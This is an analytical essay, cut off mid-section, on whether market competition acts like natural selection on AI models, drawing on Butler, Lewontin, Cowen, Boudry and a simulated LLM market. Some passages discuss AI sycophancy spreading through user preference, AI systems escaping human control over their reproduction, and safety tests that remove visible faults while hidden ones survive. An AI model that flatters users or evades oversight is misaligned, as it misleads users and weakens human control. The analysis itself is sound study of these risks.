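# Market selection and natural selection in the evolution of technology and of AI goals

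## The question and the idea of selection

Selection is any process in which some variants of a thing spread more than others because of their traits. In nature, the organisms that leave more offspring become more common, as do the products in a market that people buy, use and imitate. Biologists and economists have long compared the two processes, but the comparison gained practical importance when companies began to train artificial intelligence (AI) models and compete for customers with them. Some researchers expect this competition to produce AI systems that protect their own interests in ways that harm people. Others expect it to produce systems that please customers, which raises a different worry because customers may be pleased by things they would not choose on reflection.

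The idea that machines evolve is nearly as old as the theory of evolution. On 13 June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the future novelist Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, with the lever as their earliest ancestor, and argued that they would succeed man as master of the earth. He wrote that people were giving machines more power every day, along with self-regulating parts that would do for them what intellect had done for humans. In time, he predicted, man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

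Butler expected the machines to be kind masters, because they would need us. People feed machines, repair them and turn their remains into new ones. Above all, he wrote, machines depend on man "for even the continuance of their species" until they develop reproductive organs. He thought such organs might come eventually, since people would want them, and he noted that factories already used machines to make machines. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once, and Butler adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun.

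Butler thought that "subservience to the use of man" plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. His machines multiply because they are useful, and more and more people spend their lives tending them, so the machines never have to fight anyone for supremacy.

### Three conditions

To decide whether this is more than a figure of speech, one needs a definition of selection that does not depend on genes or bodies. The standard one comes from a geneticist. Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles:

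1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Inheritance: there is a correlation between parents and offspring in how much each contributes to future generations.

Lewontin wrote that a population will evolve while these principles hold. They define natural selection in a minimal sense. They do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and Lewontin said that it could be cultural as well as genetic. They also do not require a struggle over something scarce.

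His example is two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use, one of which divides faster than the other. Suppose that the fast strain doubles every 20 minutes and the slow one every 30 (the figures are only for illustration). In an hour one fast cell becomes eight and one slow cell becomes four. If the strains started level, the fast one now makes up two thirds of the population, and after another hour four fifths. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, gives the general rule, which biologists call the replicator dynamics. If type A has a share p of the population, and types A and B leave on average W_A and W_B offspring, then the share of A in the next generation is

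p′ = pW_A / (pW_A + (1 − p)W_B).

Nothing in the formula is specific to cells, and one of Butler's examples fits it. He observed that the watch descends from the cumbersome clocks of the thirteenth century. Timepieces vary in size, and makers start from existing movements, so each new watch resembles earlier ones. When buyers prefer small timepieces, workshops make more of them. If W is the number of new timepieces made for each old one, the watch gains on the clock just as the fast strain gains on the slow one. Butler thought the clock might go extinct, but it has not. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, make the same point about market goods in general: products vary, most descend from earlier products, and customers' purchases determine which lines flourish and which die out.

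Two features of the definition matter for products. One is that variation need not be random, as Godfrey-Smith points out, so a watchmaker who sets out to make a thinner watch supplies variation as surely as a mutation does. The other is that Lewontin's rule has exceptions: all three conditions can hold while nothing changes. Godfrey-Smith's example is a population of two large and two small individuals. The large ones leave three offspring and the small ones leave one, but one of the three turns out small, and the next generation again has two of each. The Price equation, a more general piece of bookkeeping, separates the two effects:

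Δz̄ = Cov(z, w) + E_w(Δz)

Here z is the trait, w is an individual's number of descendants relative to the average, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The first term on the right measures how much the trait and reproductive success vary together. The second measures how much descendants differ from their own ancestors. If large counts as 2 and small as 1, the first term is +0.25 and the second is −0.25, so average size does not change.

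Product designers act through the second term. They may remove a trait that customers reward, or add one that nobody asked for. Any claim about how the market affects AI models therefore has to account for the developers who decide what changes from one version to the next.

### Who or what does the selecting

Lewontin also left open why some variants do better than others. The selector is whoever or whatever determines which variants get copied. For a plant at the edge of a desert (Darwin's example, which Lewontin repeats), the selector is the environment, because drought kills some plants and not others. Selection is blind when no agent chooses and variants spread by surviving and copying themselves. A breeder selects by deciding which animals may mate. In market selection, the selector is the buyer, who pays for a product, and makers respond by producing, improving and imitating it.

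Boudry and Friederich argue that the identity of the selector does not affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but strongly affects which traits win. Their main example is dogs. Breeders have favoured meekness and obedience in many breeds, and people often kill dogs that attack humans or keep them from breeding. Other breeders have bred dogs to fight, and Lewontin's conditions hold for pit bulls as well as for spaniels.

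The buyer is harder to place in this scheme. Like a breeder, a buyer has preferences and some foresight. But a buyer chooses among products already for sale and does not decide what the maker will build next, and buyers as a group have no common plan.

### Cowen's argument

The economist Tyler Cowen took up the buyer as selector in March 2026, in *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, a short post on his blog Marginal Revolution. His argument runs roughly as follows:

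1. An AI model "reproduces" if its buyer is happy with it. A satisfied customer buys the next generation, the revenue lets the developer make more of what sells, and the customer's choice may influence other people and help to finance infrastructure around the model.
2. This rewards usefulness. It also rewards sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. Cowen thinks that both already show in the data.
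3. Nothing here matches the human case in which a harmful trait spreads through mate choice.
4. Military buyers are the main exception, since killing people is among the uses they have in mind. But armed forces value obedience to an extreme degree, so their models will evolve towards following orders, and the real risk comes from evil or badly mistaken humans.
5. The selection pressures on AI models are therefore relatively benign.

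Cowen adds that a large consumer sector might counterbalance the military one. He leaves open whether AI models used in finance will come to resemble consumer models or military ones.

Mate choice differs from customer choice because the chooser's genes are passed on together with those of the chosen mate. Some women may prefer "cads", men who sleep around. The cad is bad for the woman, but her sons may take after him and have many children of their own. Her genes then spread, and the preference for cads survives although it harms the women who have it. A product does not carry its customers' tastes in this way, so strong sales of a bad chatbot do not by themselves pass on a liking for it.

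That seems right for genes but is less clear for tastes, which people pick up from one another. Cowen himself says that one customer's choice may influence the next. If using a product can spread the taste for it, a product that is bad for its users could become more common, much as cads do. The post does not consider this possibility.

A model can be benign in the sense that it has no drive to dominate and still be bad for the person who pays for it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reaches a view close to Cowen's. It argues that competition for resources made organisms selfish, whereas developers and users select AI for usefulness, which favours submissive systems over domineering ones. But it also describes a danger in that submissiveness, because people with unrealistic beliefs or unhealthy emotions may become more extreme if an AI conversation partner confirms what they believe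 or feel. Cowen's premises give decent support to the claim that consumer models will not be hostile, but much less to the claim that they will be good for their buyers.

They also don't answer Butler's worry. Butler began from almost the same premise, that usefulness to people determines which machines multiply, but he concluded that machines would end up in charge. He thought this would happen because people would come to depend on machines, and harmless machines can create dependence too.

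### How an AI model is made and replaced

Cowen rightly puts "reproduces" in quotation marks, because a language model (the kind of AI system behind a chatbot) does not normally copy itself. Its developer first trains it by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well across a vast body of writing. The developer then tunes it by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding it for solving problems that a program can check, and adjusting it to produce answers that people, or a model of people's ratings, score higher. The last of these methods is called preference training. After testing the model, the developer releases it, either by running many identical copies of the weights on servers that customers reach through an app or a paid connection, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Some months or years later, the developer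 releases a successor, moves customers to it and usually withdraws the old model.

Copying happens at two levels. Within a model generation, developers copy the weights exactly and run more copies when more customers pay. Between generations, a new model inherits only what its developer carries over, such as data, code, design, tuning methods, and sometimes the old weights or text the old model wrote. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) likens later models' inheritance of learned improvements to Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life.

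By this description, AI models meet Lewontin's conditions. Rob Brooks (2026) says they do in *Evolvable AI*, an article for The Conversation, because people can copy models, the models' parameters, architectures and training data vary, and some variants perform in ways that make their reuse more likely. Customers influence this process indirectly. A customer's reaction to an answer affects what the developer earns, and often what the developer learns, but doesn't directly change the model's weights. The developer decides what to build. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) describes humans as controlling which lineages grow, "at least initially", by allocating computing resources. As AI systems do more of the work of designing their successors, their success at that work will also shape the traits of later systems.

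### What kind of selection, and selection for what

Knowing that AI models undergo selection is not enough to predict what they will become. Boudry, in the Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), says that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. These are separate questions, although arguments about AI often conflate them. The first is which traits selection favours. The second is what kind of selection is at work, that is, whether an environment, a breeder or a buyer determines what gets copied.

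*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how widely the answers can differ. The experiment used populations of twenty AI agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user's question. In each of 25 rounds, every agent tackled the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost an agent 500 units, so it had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, errors carried no fine, but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost one unit, so an agent had to use no more than 100 tokens to break even. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.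 No agent learned the payment rule or received feedback.

Over ten runs, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined errors. It fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens, where the evolved prompts included lines such as "You are a silent calculator". Variation, inheritance and bankruptcy worked the same way in both markets, which differed only in their payment rule.

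In a control condition, where the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The change was not statistically significant, but it means that rewording the prompts may explain part of the rise in the market that fined errors. Rewording cannot explain the collapse in the other market, since accuracy rose in the control. That other market paid 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, but its pressure for short answers also lowered accuracy, because accuracy and length of output were strongly correlated across all the agents (r = 0.82). The experiment is highly simplified, with one model, one type of sum and, in effect, customers who pay per answer and never check, although customers who cannot check an answer are fairly common outside the laboratory.

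The distinction matters for the dispute over whether competition will make AI systems selfish, as the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued. Much of that dispute concerns the kind of selection, especially whether humans will keep control of copying. Even if they do, they may not get the traits they intend. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that human-controlled breeding of AI can go wrong because evaluators can judge increasingly complex systems only by their outward behaviour, and such tests have a limited chance of revealing rare catastrophic failures. Most buyers have less information about a system than its developer's testers do.

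## Natural selection, breeding and buying compared

Breeders judged animals by outward signs long before anyone tested an AI model that way, and Darwin built his case for natural selection on their work. He began with methodical selection, in which a breeder has a definite aim and picks mates to reach it. In Saxony, some men selected merino sheep for a living. They put each sheep on a table and studied it three times, months apart, to breed only from the best. The pigeon breeder Sir John Sebright used to say he could produce any feather in three years, but needed six for a head and beak.

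Darwin then turned to unconscious selection. A man who keeps pointers wants good dogs, so he gets the best he can and breeds from the best of his own. He doesn't intend to change the breed, but over centuries this practice changes it. Darwin believed that King Charles's spaniel had altered a good deal in this way since that king's reign. Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026), in *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance*, describe this middle case as Darwin's bridge to natural selection, because people still select but without a plan to change the breed. Unconscious selection also preserves traits that nobody had in mind, when they come along with traits that people value. In natural selection nobody chooses, and drought, hunger and predators determine which animals survive and breed. Some of Darwin's contemporaries rejected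 this comparison between breeding and nature. Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently, thought that evidence from domestic animals could not support claims about the origin of species.

Darwin also saw two differences between the breeder and nature. The first, he wrote in *Origin of Species*, is that man can act only on "external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on every internal organ. A breeder cannot favour the ewe with the better liver unless the difference shows, but a hard winter kills the ewe with the worse liver whether or not anyone knows about it. The second is that man selects for his own good. Pigeon fanciers bred the pouter for its enormous crop because they liked the look of it, whereas natural selection favours a trait only if it helps the bird that has it.

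Breeding for visible traits can harm traits that breeders cannot see. Many breeders mated close relatives to make a desirable appearance consistent, and Darwin recorded that Shorthorn cattle, after decades of this, produced more malformed calves than other breeds. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. Buyers are in much the same position. Someone choosing a chatbot sees its answers and its price, and chooses for their own purposes. Their choice does not select for or against traits that never show in the answers, unless those traits are linked to ones that do.

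### More and less Darwinian populations

Lewontin's three conditions don't distinguish breeding sheep for meat from natural selection among sheep in the snow. Godfrey-Smith proposed a finer scheme that places populations in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions run from textbook cases of natural selection to marginal ones. Boudry and Friederich use this scheme to compare AI with living things.

One way to compare the three processes is by how accurately variants are copied. Copying must be accurate enough for a good variant to spread before errors destroy it, but not perfect, because then no new variants would appear. In cells with a nucleus, proofreading and repair generally keep mutations to at most one per ten billion DNA letters copied.

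Smoothness is a property of the fitness landscape, an imaginary terrain in which similar variants lie close together and height represents reproductive success. If the landscape is smooth, a slight change to an organism has only a slight effect on its success, so a lineage can climb by small steps. A small change can be ruinous on a rugged landscape, and no small step leads from one peak to the next.

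Godfrey-Smith also asks how far success depends on intrinsic traits. If lightning kills half a herd, for example, the survivors' traits had nothing to do with their survival.

Vertical inheritance passes traits from parents to offspring, producing a tree with separate branches. Horizontal inheritance passes them between contemporaries, as when bacteria exchange genes or a company copies a rival's feature. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection becomes less effective as improvements cross between lineages. That seems right for whole lineages but less so for single traits. A gene for antibiotic resistance spreads faster because bacteria can pass it to each other, and a profitable way of tuning chatbots could spread among developers for the same reason.

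The philosopher Daniel Dennett contrasted kinds of design by whether they work from the bottom up or the top down, whether the search for improvements is random or directed, and how much anyone understands the process. On these scales, much of human culture has become less Darwinian, because people now codify languages and laws that earlier generations mostly just copied. Boudry and Friederich think it matters more whether selection is directed than whether variation is.

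The table gives a rough placing of four kinds of lineage on these dimensions.

| | Bacterium | Dog breed | Car model | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying fidelity | Very high, with rare mutations | High for each gene, but sex reshuffles the genes | High on the production line; engineers redraw the next model | Exact within a release; developers may rebuild much of the next one |
| Fitness landscape | Often fairly smooth | Fairly smooth for size or coat | Rugged where many parts must fit together | Smooth enough for training by small steps; less certain for changes of design |
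| Dependence of success on intrinsic traits | High, apart from accidents | High for traits that breeders can see | Partial: brand, price and dealers also count | Partial: brand, price and distribution also count |
| Inheritance | Vertical, with much gene exchange | Vertical, with occasional crosses | Vertical and horizontal | Vertical and horizontal, especially where developers publish weights |
| Source of variation | Undirected mutation | Undirected mutation and chosen matings | Engineers' designs | Developers' designs and automated training |
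| Understanding of the design | None | Breeders know what they want, but little of how genes produce it | Engineers understand most of the mechanism | Developers understand the training method better than the result |

Developers plan the changes to an AI model, as car makers do with a car, but their limited understanding of the result is closer to a dog breeder's. Boudry and Friederich similarly say that the opacity of AI systems returns engineers to something like breeding before genetics, when people worked by trial and error. They deny that this makes selection blind, since a breeder who knows nothing of DNA still decides which animals mate. That is fair, but Darwin's point about visible traits then applies fully. A car maker can check the drawings of a brake as well as the brake itself, whereas an AI developer has to rely far more on watching how the model behaves.

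### Who controls reproduction

A population of animals is commonly considered domesticated if people control its reproduction by deciding which animals breed. By this criterion, animals that escape and choose their own mates become feral. Alvarez Tostado Reyes and colleagues trace the criterion to nineteenth-century specialist circles such as the acclimatisation societies, and many modern definitions still use it.

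Fighting dogs are as domesticated as lapdogs, however dangerous they may be, because their owners choose which dogs mate. Boudry and Friederich apply the same reasoning to weapons and conclude that an AI system that an army selected for lethality would count as domesticated as long as the army controlled its copying.

House cats are harder to place, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich report that biologists often regard cats' domestication as incomplete at best. Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, uses cats to argue against a rival definition, which counts a population as domesticated if it sustains itself and lives only in surroundings that people have made. Cats depend on such surroundings in Europe but thrive in the wild in Australia, so moving them from one to the other could change their category without any evolution.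 The definition also counts bed bugs as domesticated and excludes racehorses. Kohl proposes asking instead whether a population has adapted genetically to human use, through either breeding or natural selection.

Biologists have not agreed on a definition of domestication. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, compared dozens of published definitions and identified nine recurring conditions. They reject control, intention and benefit to humans as requirements, partly because rye and oats probably began as weeds in other crops. That makes sense for studying how farming began. But predicting which traits will spread next still requires knowing who is choosing, which the reproduction test checks directly.

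Feral dogs fail the test, although their ancestors passed it. *What do we owe feral animals?* finds that feral animals fit awkwardly into several schemes that sort animals by their relation to people. Their history explains why. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* remarked that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. The reader gave no data, but when people lose control of breeding and selection begins to favour different traits, the traits that earlier breeders favoured do take time to fade, if they fade at all.

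Thousands of medieval growers each decided which plants to keep growing, and none of them ran a breeding programme. Boudry uses this case to answer Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who had argued that when many people can copy and modify AI models cheaply, the result looks more like ecology than husbandry. He replies that many selectors with different tastes are still selectors. He is right by the reproduction test, because people chose which seed to plant, even though nobody planned what the variety would become.

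This reasoning does not apply to the weeds in the same fields. Spengler and colleagues describe crop mimicry, in which weeds escape removal by coming to resemble the crop. Farmers pull up the weeds they recognise, the lookalikes survive to set seed, and weeding gets harder. Farmers determine which weeds spread, but they only partly control the weeds' reproduction and would prefer to have no weeds. Safety testing could have a similar effect on AI models if it removed visible faults and left hidden ones. Unlike farmers dealing with weeds, however, a developer can withdraw an entire model.

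The test also shows only who is in control now. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that past breeding selected traits with no effect on human control of reproduction, whereas selecting AI for cognitive capacity may weaken that control. The claim about past breeding is too strong. Alvarez Tostado Reyes and colleagues list docility among the typical targets of breeding, and a docile animal is easier to pen and to mate. Breeding has therefore affected human control of animals, often by strengthening it. We cannot tell from the history of livestock whether greater cognitive capacity would weaken control.

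### Is a mass of buyers a breeder?

Of Darwin's three kinds of selection, buying is most like unconscious selection. Like Darwin's pointer owner, a buyer wants a good specimen now, has no plan for the line, and alters it through many small choices. But the pointer owner bred from his own dogs and the medieval grower sowed his own seed, whereas a person who subscribes to a chatbot does not copy it. The developer, who consults sales figures, does the breeding, often quite methodically.

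A mass of buyers is something between a breeder and an environment. Each buyer chooses, but no single buyer sets overall demand, so a developer must adapt to it much as it would to a climate, and may fail if it misjudges it. Unlike a climate, buyers can read reviews, regret purchases and be swayed by advertising. People who download a model's weights and modify them are closer to the medieval growers, since they make copies themselves.

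Breeders with different aims have produced many kinds of dogs, and Boudry expects a variety of users to make it less likely that AI systems all converge on one type, such as a selfish one. However, Spengler and colleagues describe parallel and convergent changes in separate domesticated lineages, which many scholars group together as a "domestication syndrome". In cereals, one such change is a tougher stalk that holds on to its seeds. Farmers produced it without needing to coordinate, because they harvested in similar ways. Many selectors produce variety only where they want different things. Chatbot users differ in most of their tastes, but a great many may like being told they are right, so their choices could still make AI systems similar in that respect.

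### Cads and customers

In his Marginal Revolution post, Cowen claims that AI markets contain nothing comparable to the preference for cads. To judge the claim, one has to know how mate choice can spread a preference that does its owner no good. The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher described the best-known mechanism, now called Fisher's runaway process, in the early twentieth century. Suppose that some female birds prefer males with long tails, and that offspring can inherit both the tail and the preference:

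1. Females with the preference mate with long-tailed males.
2. Their offspring tend to inherit genes for both, although only the sons grow the long tails and only the daughters do the choosing.
3. Long-tailed sons attract more mates, so genes for long tails spread, and genes for the preference spread with them.
4. As more females prefer long tails, a long tail brings even more mates, and the cycle repeats until the tail becomes too costly to the males.

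In the Price equation, let z be the strength of the inherited preference, including in males who carry the genes for it without expressing them. The covariance of z with reproductive success is positive because males who carry these genes tend to have long tails, which attract females. The preference therefore spreads even if long tails have no other benefit.

The "sexy son" idea applies this to a female whose choice of mate leaves her with fewer children. In an invented example, a woman would have six children with a faithful man but four with a cad, who helps less. Half the children are sons. Every child has two children, except the cad's sons, who take after their father and have five each. She would have 12 grandchildren with the faithful man and 14 with the cad, so a preference for cads can spread even though it leaves her with two fewer children. The advantage shrinks as cads become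 common, because they compete for the same women. In many mathematical models, even a slight disadvantage to choosy females halts Fisher's process unless something keeps producing unattractive males. The cad story has weaker support in biology than Cowen's use of it suggests.

No genes link a product to a taste for it, so the nearest market counterpart to Fisher's process is buying a product because other people buy it. Each sale makes the product more visible, some onlookers imitate the buyer, and others then imitate them. In both processes popularity leads to more popularity, and in a market a small early lead can spread a product further than its usefulness would. Popularity may even become a real benefit, as it does for a father whose sons tend to inherit his popularity. Users of a popular messaging service benefit because they find more friends on it, which economists call a network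 effect.

A bad product could spread in this way. Suppose that each user wins over r new users a month on average, and that a share q of users gives up each month. Use grows whenever r is greater than q. The good that the product does its users affects growth only by changing how many people they recruit or how soon they quit.

The parallel fails in other respects. The woman's genes gain through her grandchildren what she lost in children, but nothing compensates the customer for a bad product. The customer can cancel or switch to a rival that satisfies the same taste better, and the maker can redesign the product when complaints mount. Following the crowd is also often sensible, since a product that many people keep using probably has some merit.

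These differences support Cowen's view when customers notice the harm and can leave. Customers are less protected when harm is slow or hard to trace, because they may recruit friends before they have any reason to quit. Addiction removes much of the protection by lowering q directly. Boudry himself mentions the cigarette, which tobacco companies designed to be appealing and addictive. Cowen's conclusion that the pressures on AI models are relatively benign therefore needs more support than the absence of cads.

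### When talk of selfishness adds information

People may describe a product as selfish if it can spread without doing its users any good. The biologist Richard Dawkins popularized this usage with the "selfish gene", a metaphor that treats a gene as if it were an agent trying to get itself copied. Boudry and Friederich find the metaphor useful for blind evolution but misleading where somebody chooses what gets copied. Cocker spaniels have floppy ears because people like them and breed from dogs that have them, so there is no need to say that the dogs' genes manipulate breeders by producing irresistible puppies. Boudry makes the same point about poodles and their fluffiness.

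In a harder example, which Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues asked who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sucrose, or cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicant. Spengler and colleagues go further and suggest that, from the plants' perspective, maize, wheat and soya have manipulated people into changing nearly every ecosystem on Earth.

One way to judge such statements is to ask whether they predict anything that the selector's tastes alone would not. They add nothing for the poodle or the sugar beet. Growers wanted sugar, which explains both the sweeter root and the larger area planted with beet. The statements do add something for mimic weeds. No farmer wants weeds that look like wheat, so one can predict the resemblance only by asking what helps a weed get its seeds into next year's field. Boudry and Friederich accept that the same is true of superstitions and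 catchy tunes, which people copy without much reflection and sometimes against their own interests.

By this standard, we can explain sycophancy in chatbots without assuming that the model is selfish. Users like agreement, and developers adjust their models towards what users like. This kind of explanation works best when the taste existed before the product, as the taste for sweetness existed before sugar beet. In Fisher's process, by contrast, the spread of long tails helped to spread the preference for them. Likewise, when people buy what others buy, earlier sales create part of the demand. Saying that such a product sells because customers like it leaves out how they came to like it, so it is worth asking what helped the product to get copied, as one would ask about a gene.

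## How technologies evolve through purchase and design

What helps a product get copied depends on what counts as a copy. When one chatbot displaces another, the successful product spreads, along with its components and its developer's working methods. Each of these is the subject of a different theory of technological evolution, and the theories disagree about what varies, what later versions inherit and what gets selected.

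### Artefacts, routines and parts

In *The Evolution of Technology* (1988), the historian George Basalla argued that every new artefact, even one that looks unprecedented, descends from earlier ones, in the sense that makers start from things that already exist. He traced Eli Whitney's cotton gin to the Indian charka, a hand-cranked gin with rollers, and pointed out that Joseph Henry's early electric motor had a rocking beam like a steam engine's. Makers also produce far more variety than people need. Basalla noted Karl Marx's surprise that Birmingham made five hundred kinds of hammer. Society then keeps some variants for economic, military or cultural reasons. The need for an artefact often arises after its invention; the car, for example, was not invented in response to a shortage of horses.

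In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter treat a firm's routines, such as its regular ways of setting prices, testing products or choosing research, as its inherited traits. Routines persist because staff keep practising them. When profits fall too low, the firm looks for better routines and may copy a rival's. Profitable firms expand, so their routines spread through more of the industry. Nelson and Winter called their theory Lamarckian because firms change in response to trouble and keep what they learn.

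In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur argued that new technologies combine existing ones and then become parts for later combinations. A jet engine, for example, combines a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine, and no series of small changes to a piston engine would produce one. Arthur and Wolfgang Polak tested the idea with a program that started from a simple logic gate, wired parts together at random and kept circuits that met a listed need better, or with fewer parts, than earlier ones. It eventually built circuits that add eight-digit binary numbers, but this depended on the list including simpler needs, which intermediate circuits could meet and so be kept.

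All three accounts fit a chatbot. It takes its format and tone from earlier chatbots, its developer's routines shape how it behaves, and it runs on chips descended from video-game hardware, using a network design that researchers first published for machine translation. But the choice of unit affects what one expects after a product fails. If a developer withdraws a model that flatters its users but keeps the training routine that produced it, the next model may flatter them too.

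### What the market rewards

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian asked what economists could still predict if businesspeople could not foresee the results of their decisions. He answered that firms that make a profit survive and firms that lose money disappear, whatever the reasoning behind their decisions.

He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving the next day, although no traveller planned a route. If someone moves the stations to another road, the pattern of traffic changes without any driver changing course.

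A firm can survive without maximizing profit because it only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. Long survival does not prove skill either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century may therefore have been lucky, and we cannot tell without knowing how many others started.

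Winter objected that Alchian had not explained how success gets passed on. If a firm makes money by accident and doesn't know what it did right, the firm may not do the same thing again, and rivals cannot learn what worked. Alchian did include imitation and trial and error in his argument, but Nelson and Winter used routines to explain inheritance more definitely.

Competition among AI models selects for profit, and buyers' satisfaction matters only through its effect on profit. In an invented example, chatbot A satisfies nine users in ten and chatbot B satisfies six in ten. Both cost $10 a month per user to run, but A earns $8 a month per user and B earns $15. B's developer can pay for more servers and training, while A's must raise its price, cut its costs or close. Cowen argues directly from happy customers to more copies of the model, leaving out whether those customers are profitable.

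Assuming that profitable changes also benefit users is often harmless, because unhappy customers tend to leave and stop paying. But a change that raises profit can spread even if it makes users slightly worse off, and an improvement that users love gives a developer no advantage if it brings in no money. Investors can also keep a loss-making firm alive for years if they expect profits later, so selection among young companies depends partly on what investors think of their future.

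### Selection and redesign in one equation

Buyers change the mix of chatbots in use by moving between products, and developers change it by altering the products. With ordinary growth factors, not yet divided by their average, the Price equation separates the two effects as follows:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a product's score on some trait, and z̄ is the average score. The growth factor w is a product's number of users in the next period divided by its number now, and w̄ is the average growth factor. Δz is the difference in score between a product and its successor. Every average weights products by their current share of users.

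Cov(w, z)/w̄ is again the effect of selection, here among products. E(wΔz)/w̄ is the effect of redesign, weighted toward products that are growing quickly because more people will use their successors.

Suppose two chatbots have equal market shares. The first scores 0.2 for flattery and has a growth factor of 1.0. The second scores 0.6 and has a growth factor of 1.5.

1. The average flattery score is 0.40, and the average growth factor is 1.25.
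2. After one period the first chatbot has 40% of users and the second has 60%. If neither has changed, the average score is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.44. The covariance is 0.05, and dividing it by 1.25 gives the same increase of 0.04.
3. Now suppose that the second developer retrains the successor down to 0.5. The redesign term is 0.5 × 1.5 × (−0.1)/1.25 = −0.06.
4. The total change is 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02, so the average falls to 0.38.

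Average flattery falls even though the more flattering product gained users. But if both growth factors stay the same and nobody retrains again, selection brings the average back up to about 0.41 in the next period.

Redesign can also add to the effect of selection. Suppose that the second developer changes nothing, while the first notices its rival's growth and retrains its successor up to 0.4. The redesign term is then +0.08, twice the effect of selection, and the average rises to 0.52. Such imitation could change chatbots faster than customers' switching does.

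The second chatbot might be cheaper, so the covariance doesn't show that flattery caused the growth. If flattery did cause it, the example leaves out a disadvantage for the developer who retrained, because a less flattering successor would also grow more slowly. Alchian's argument is then a reason to doubt that this restraint would survive competition from a developer who doesn't share it.

### Two million models

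A developer's decisions are usually private, but a partial record exists for models whose weights are public. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where people publish models for others to download and adapt. Many uploaders state which model they started from, so the researchers could draw family trees. One base model from IBM had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, and some lineages ran to nearly 40 generations.

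The researchers treated each model's metadata, a short structured description of details such as its licence, languages and task, as its DNA. To compare two models, they counted the terms in each description, gave rare terms more weight and calculated how much the two descriptions overlapped. They compared only fine-tuned models, which people make by training an existing model further, and they sampled pairs of relatives because the largest families contain too many to compare them all.

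Descriptions of related models resembled each other much more than those of random pairs did, which shows inheritance. But siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent, were more alike than parent and child. Random copying errors would give the opposite result, because two siblings would drift from the parent independently and differ from each other about twice as much as either differed from the parent. Laufer and colleagues concluded that people who fine-tune the same model tend to change it in similar ways.

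Individual traits also changed in consistent directions. The licence differed in about 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, and 84% of these changes were consistent with a single ordering of the twenty most common licences. Licences mostly changed from restrictive or commercial to permissive, sometimes apparently against the terms of the original licence. Descendants listed fewer languages and shifted towards English. Their documentation was about half as long as their parents', and about 30% of derivative models had documentation labelled as automatically generated.

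Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressure may explain some of these trends, such as the move to English. But they measured the change from parent to child (Δz in the Price equation), not whether models with permissive licences go on to have more descendants, as selection would require. Developers may be making these changes in response to demand, or they may just be doing what is easy.

Labels also don't reliably show how a model behaves. If two people use the same fine-tuning software and it fills in the same fields, their models' labels will look alike even if the models behave differently. The researchers acknowledge that changes to the site affect what people report, and that they did not examine the models' weights. Their study is good evidence that people copy and alter models in patterned ways, but it cannot show whether related models tend to share traits such as honesty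 or flattery.

### Does demand direct invention?

If developers redesign products to meet demand, redesign and selection will usually change products in the same direction. Economists have argued for decades about how far demand directs invention. Jacob Schmookler made the best-known case for demand's influence in the 1960s, and *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer, 1982) sets out his two premises. The first is that many people can invent, and they turn to whatever promises a profit. The second is that a larger market attracts more invention, partly because success there pays more and partly because more inventive people come across its problems.

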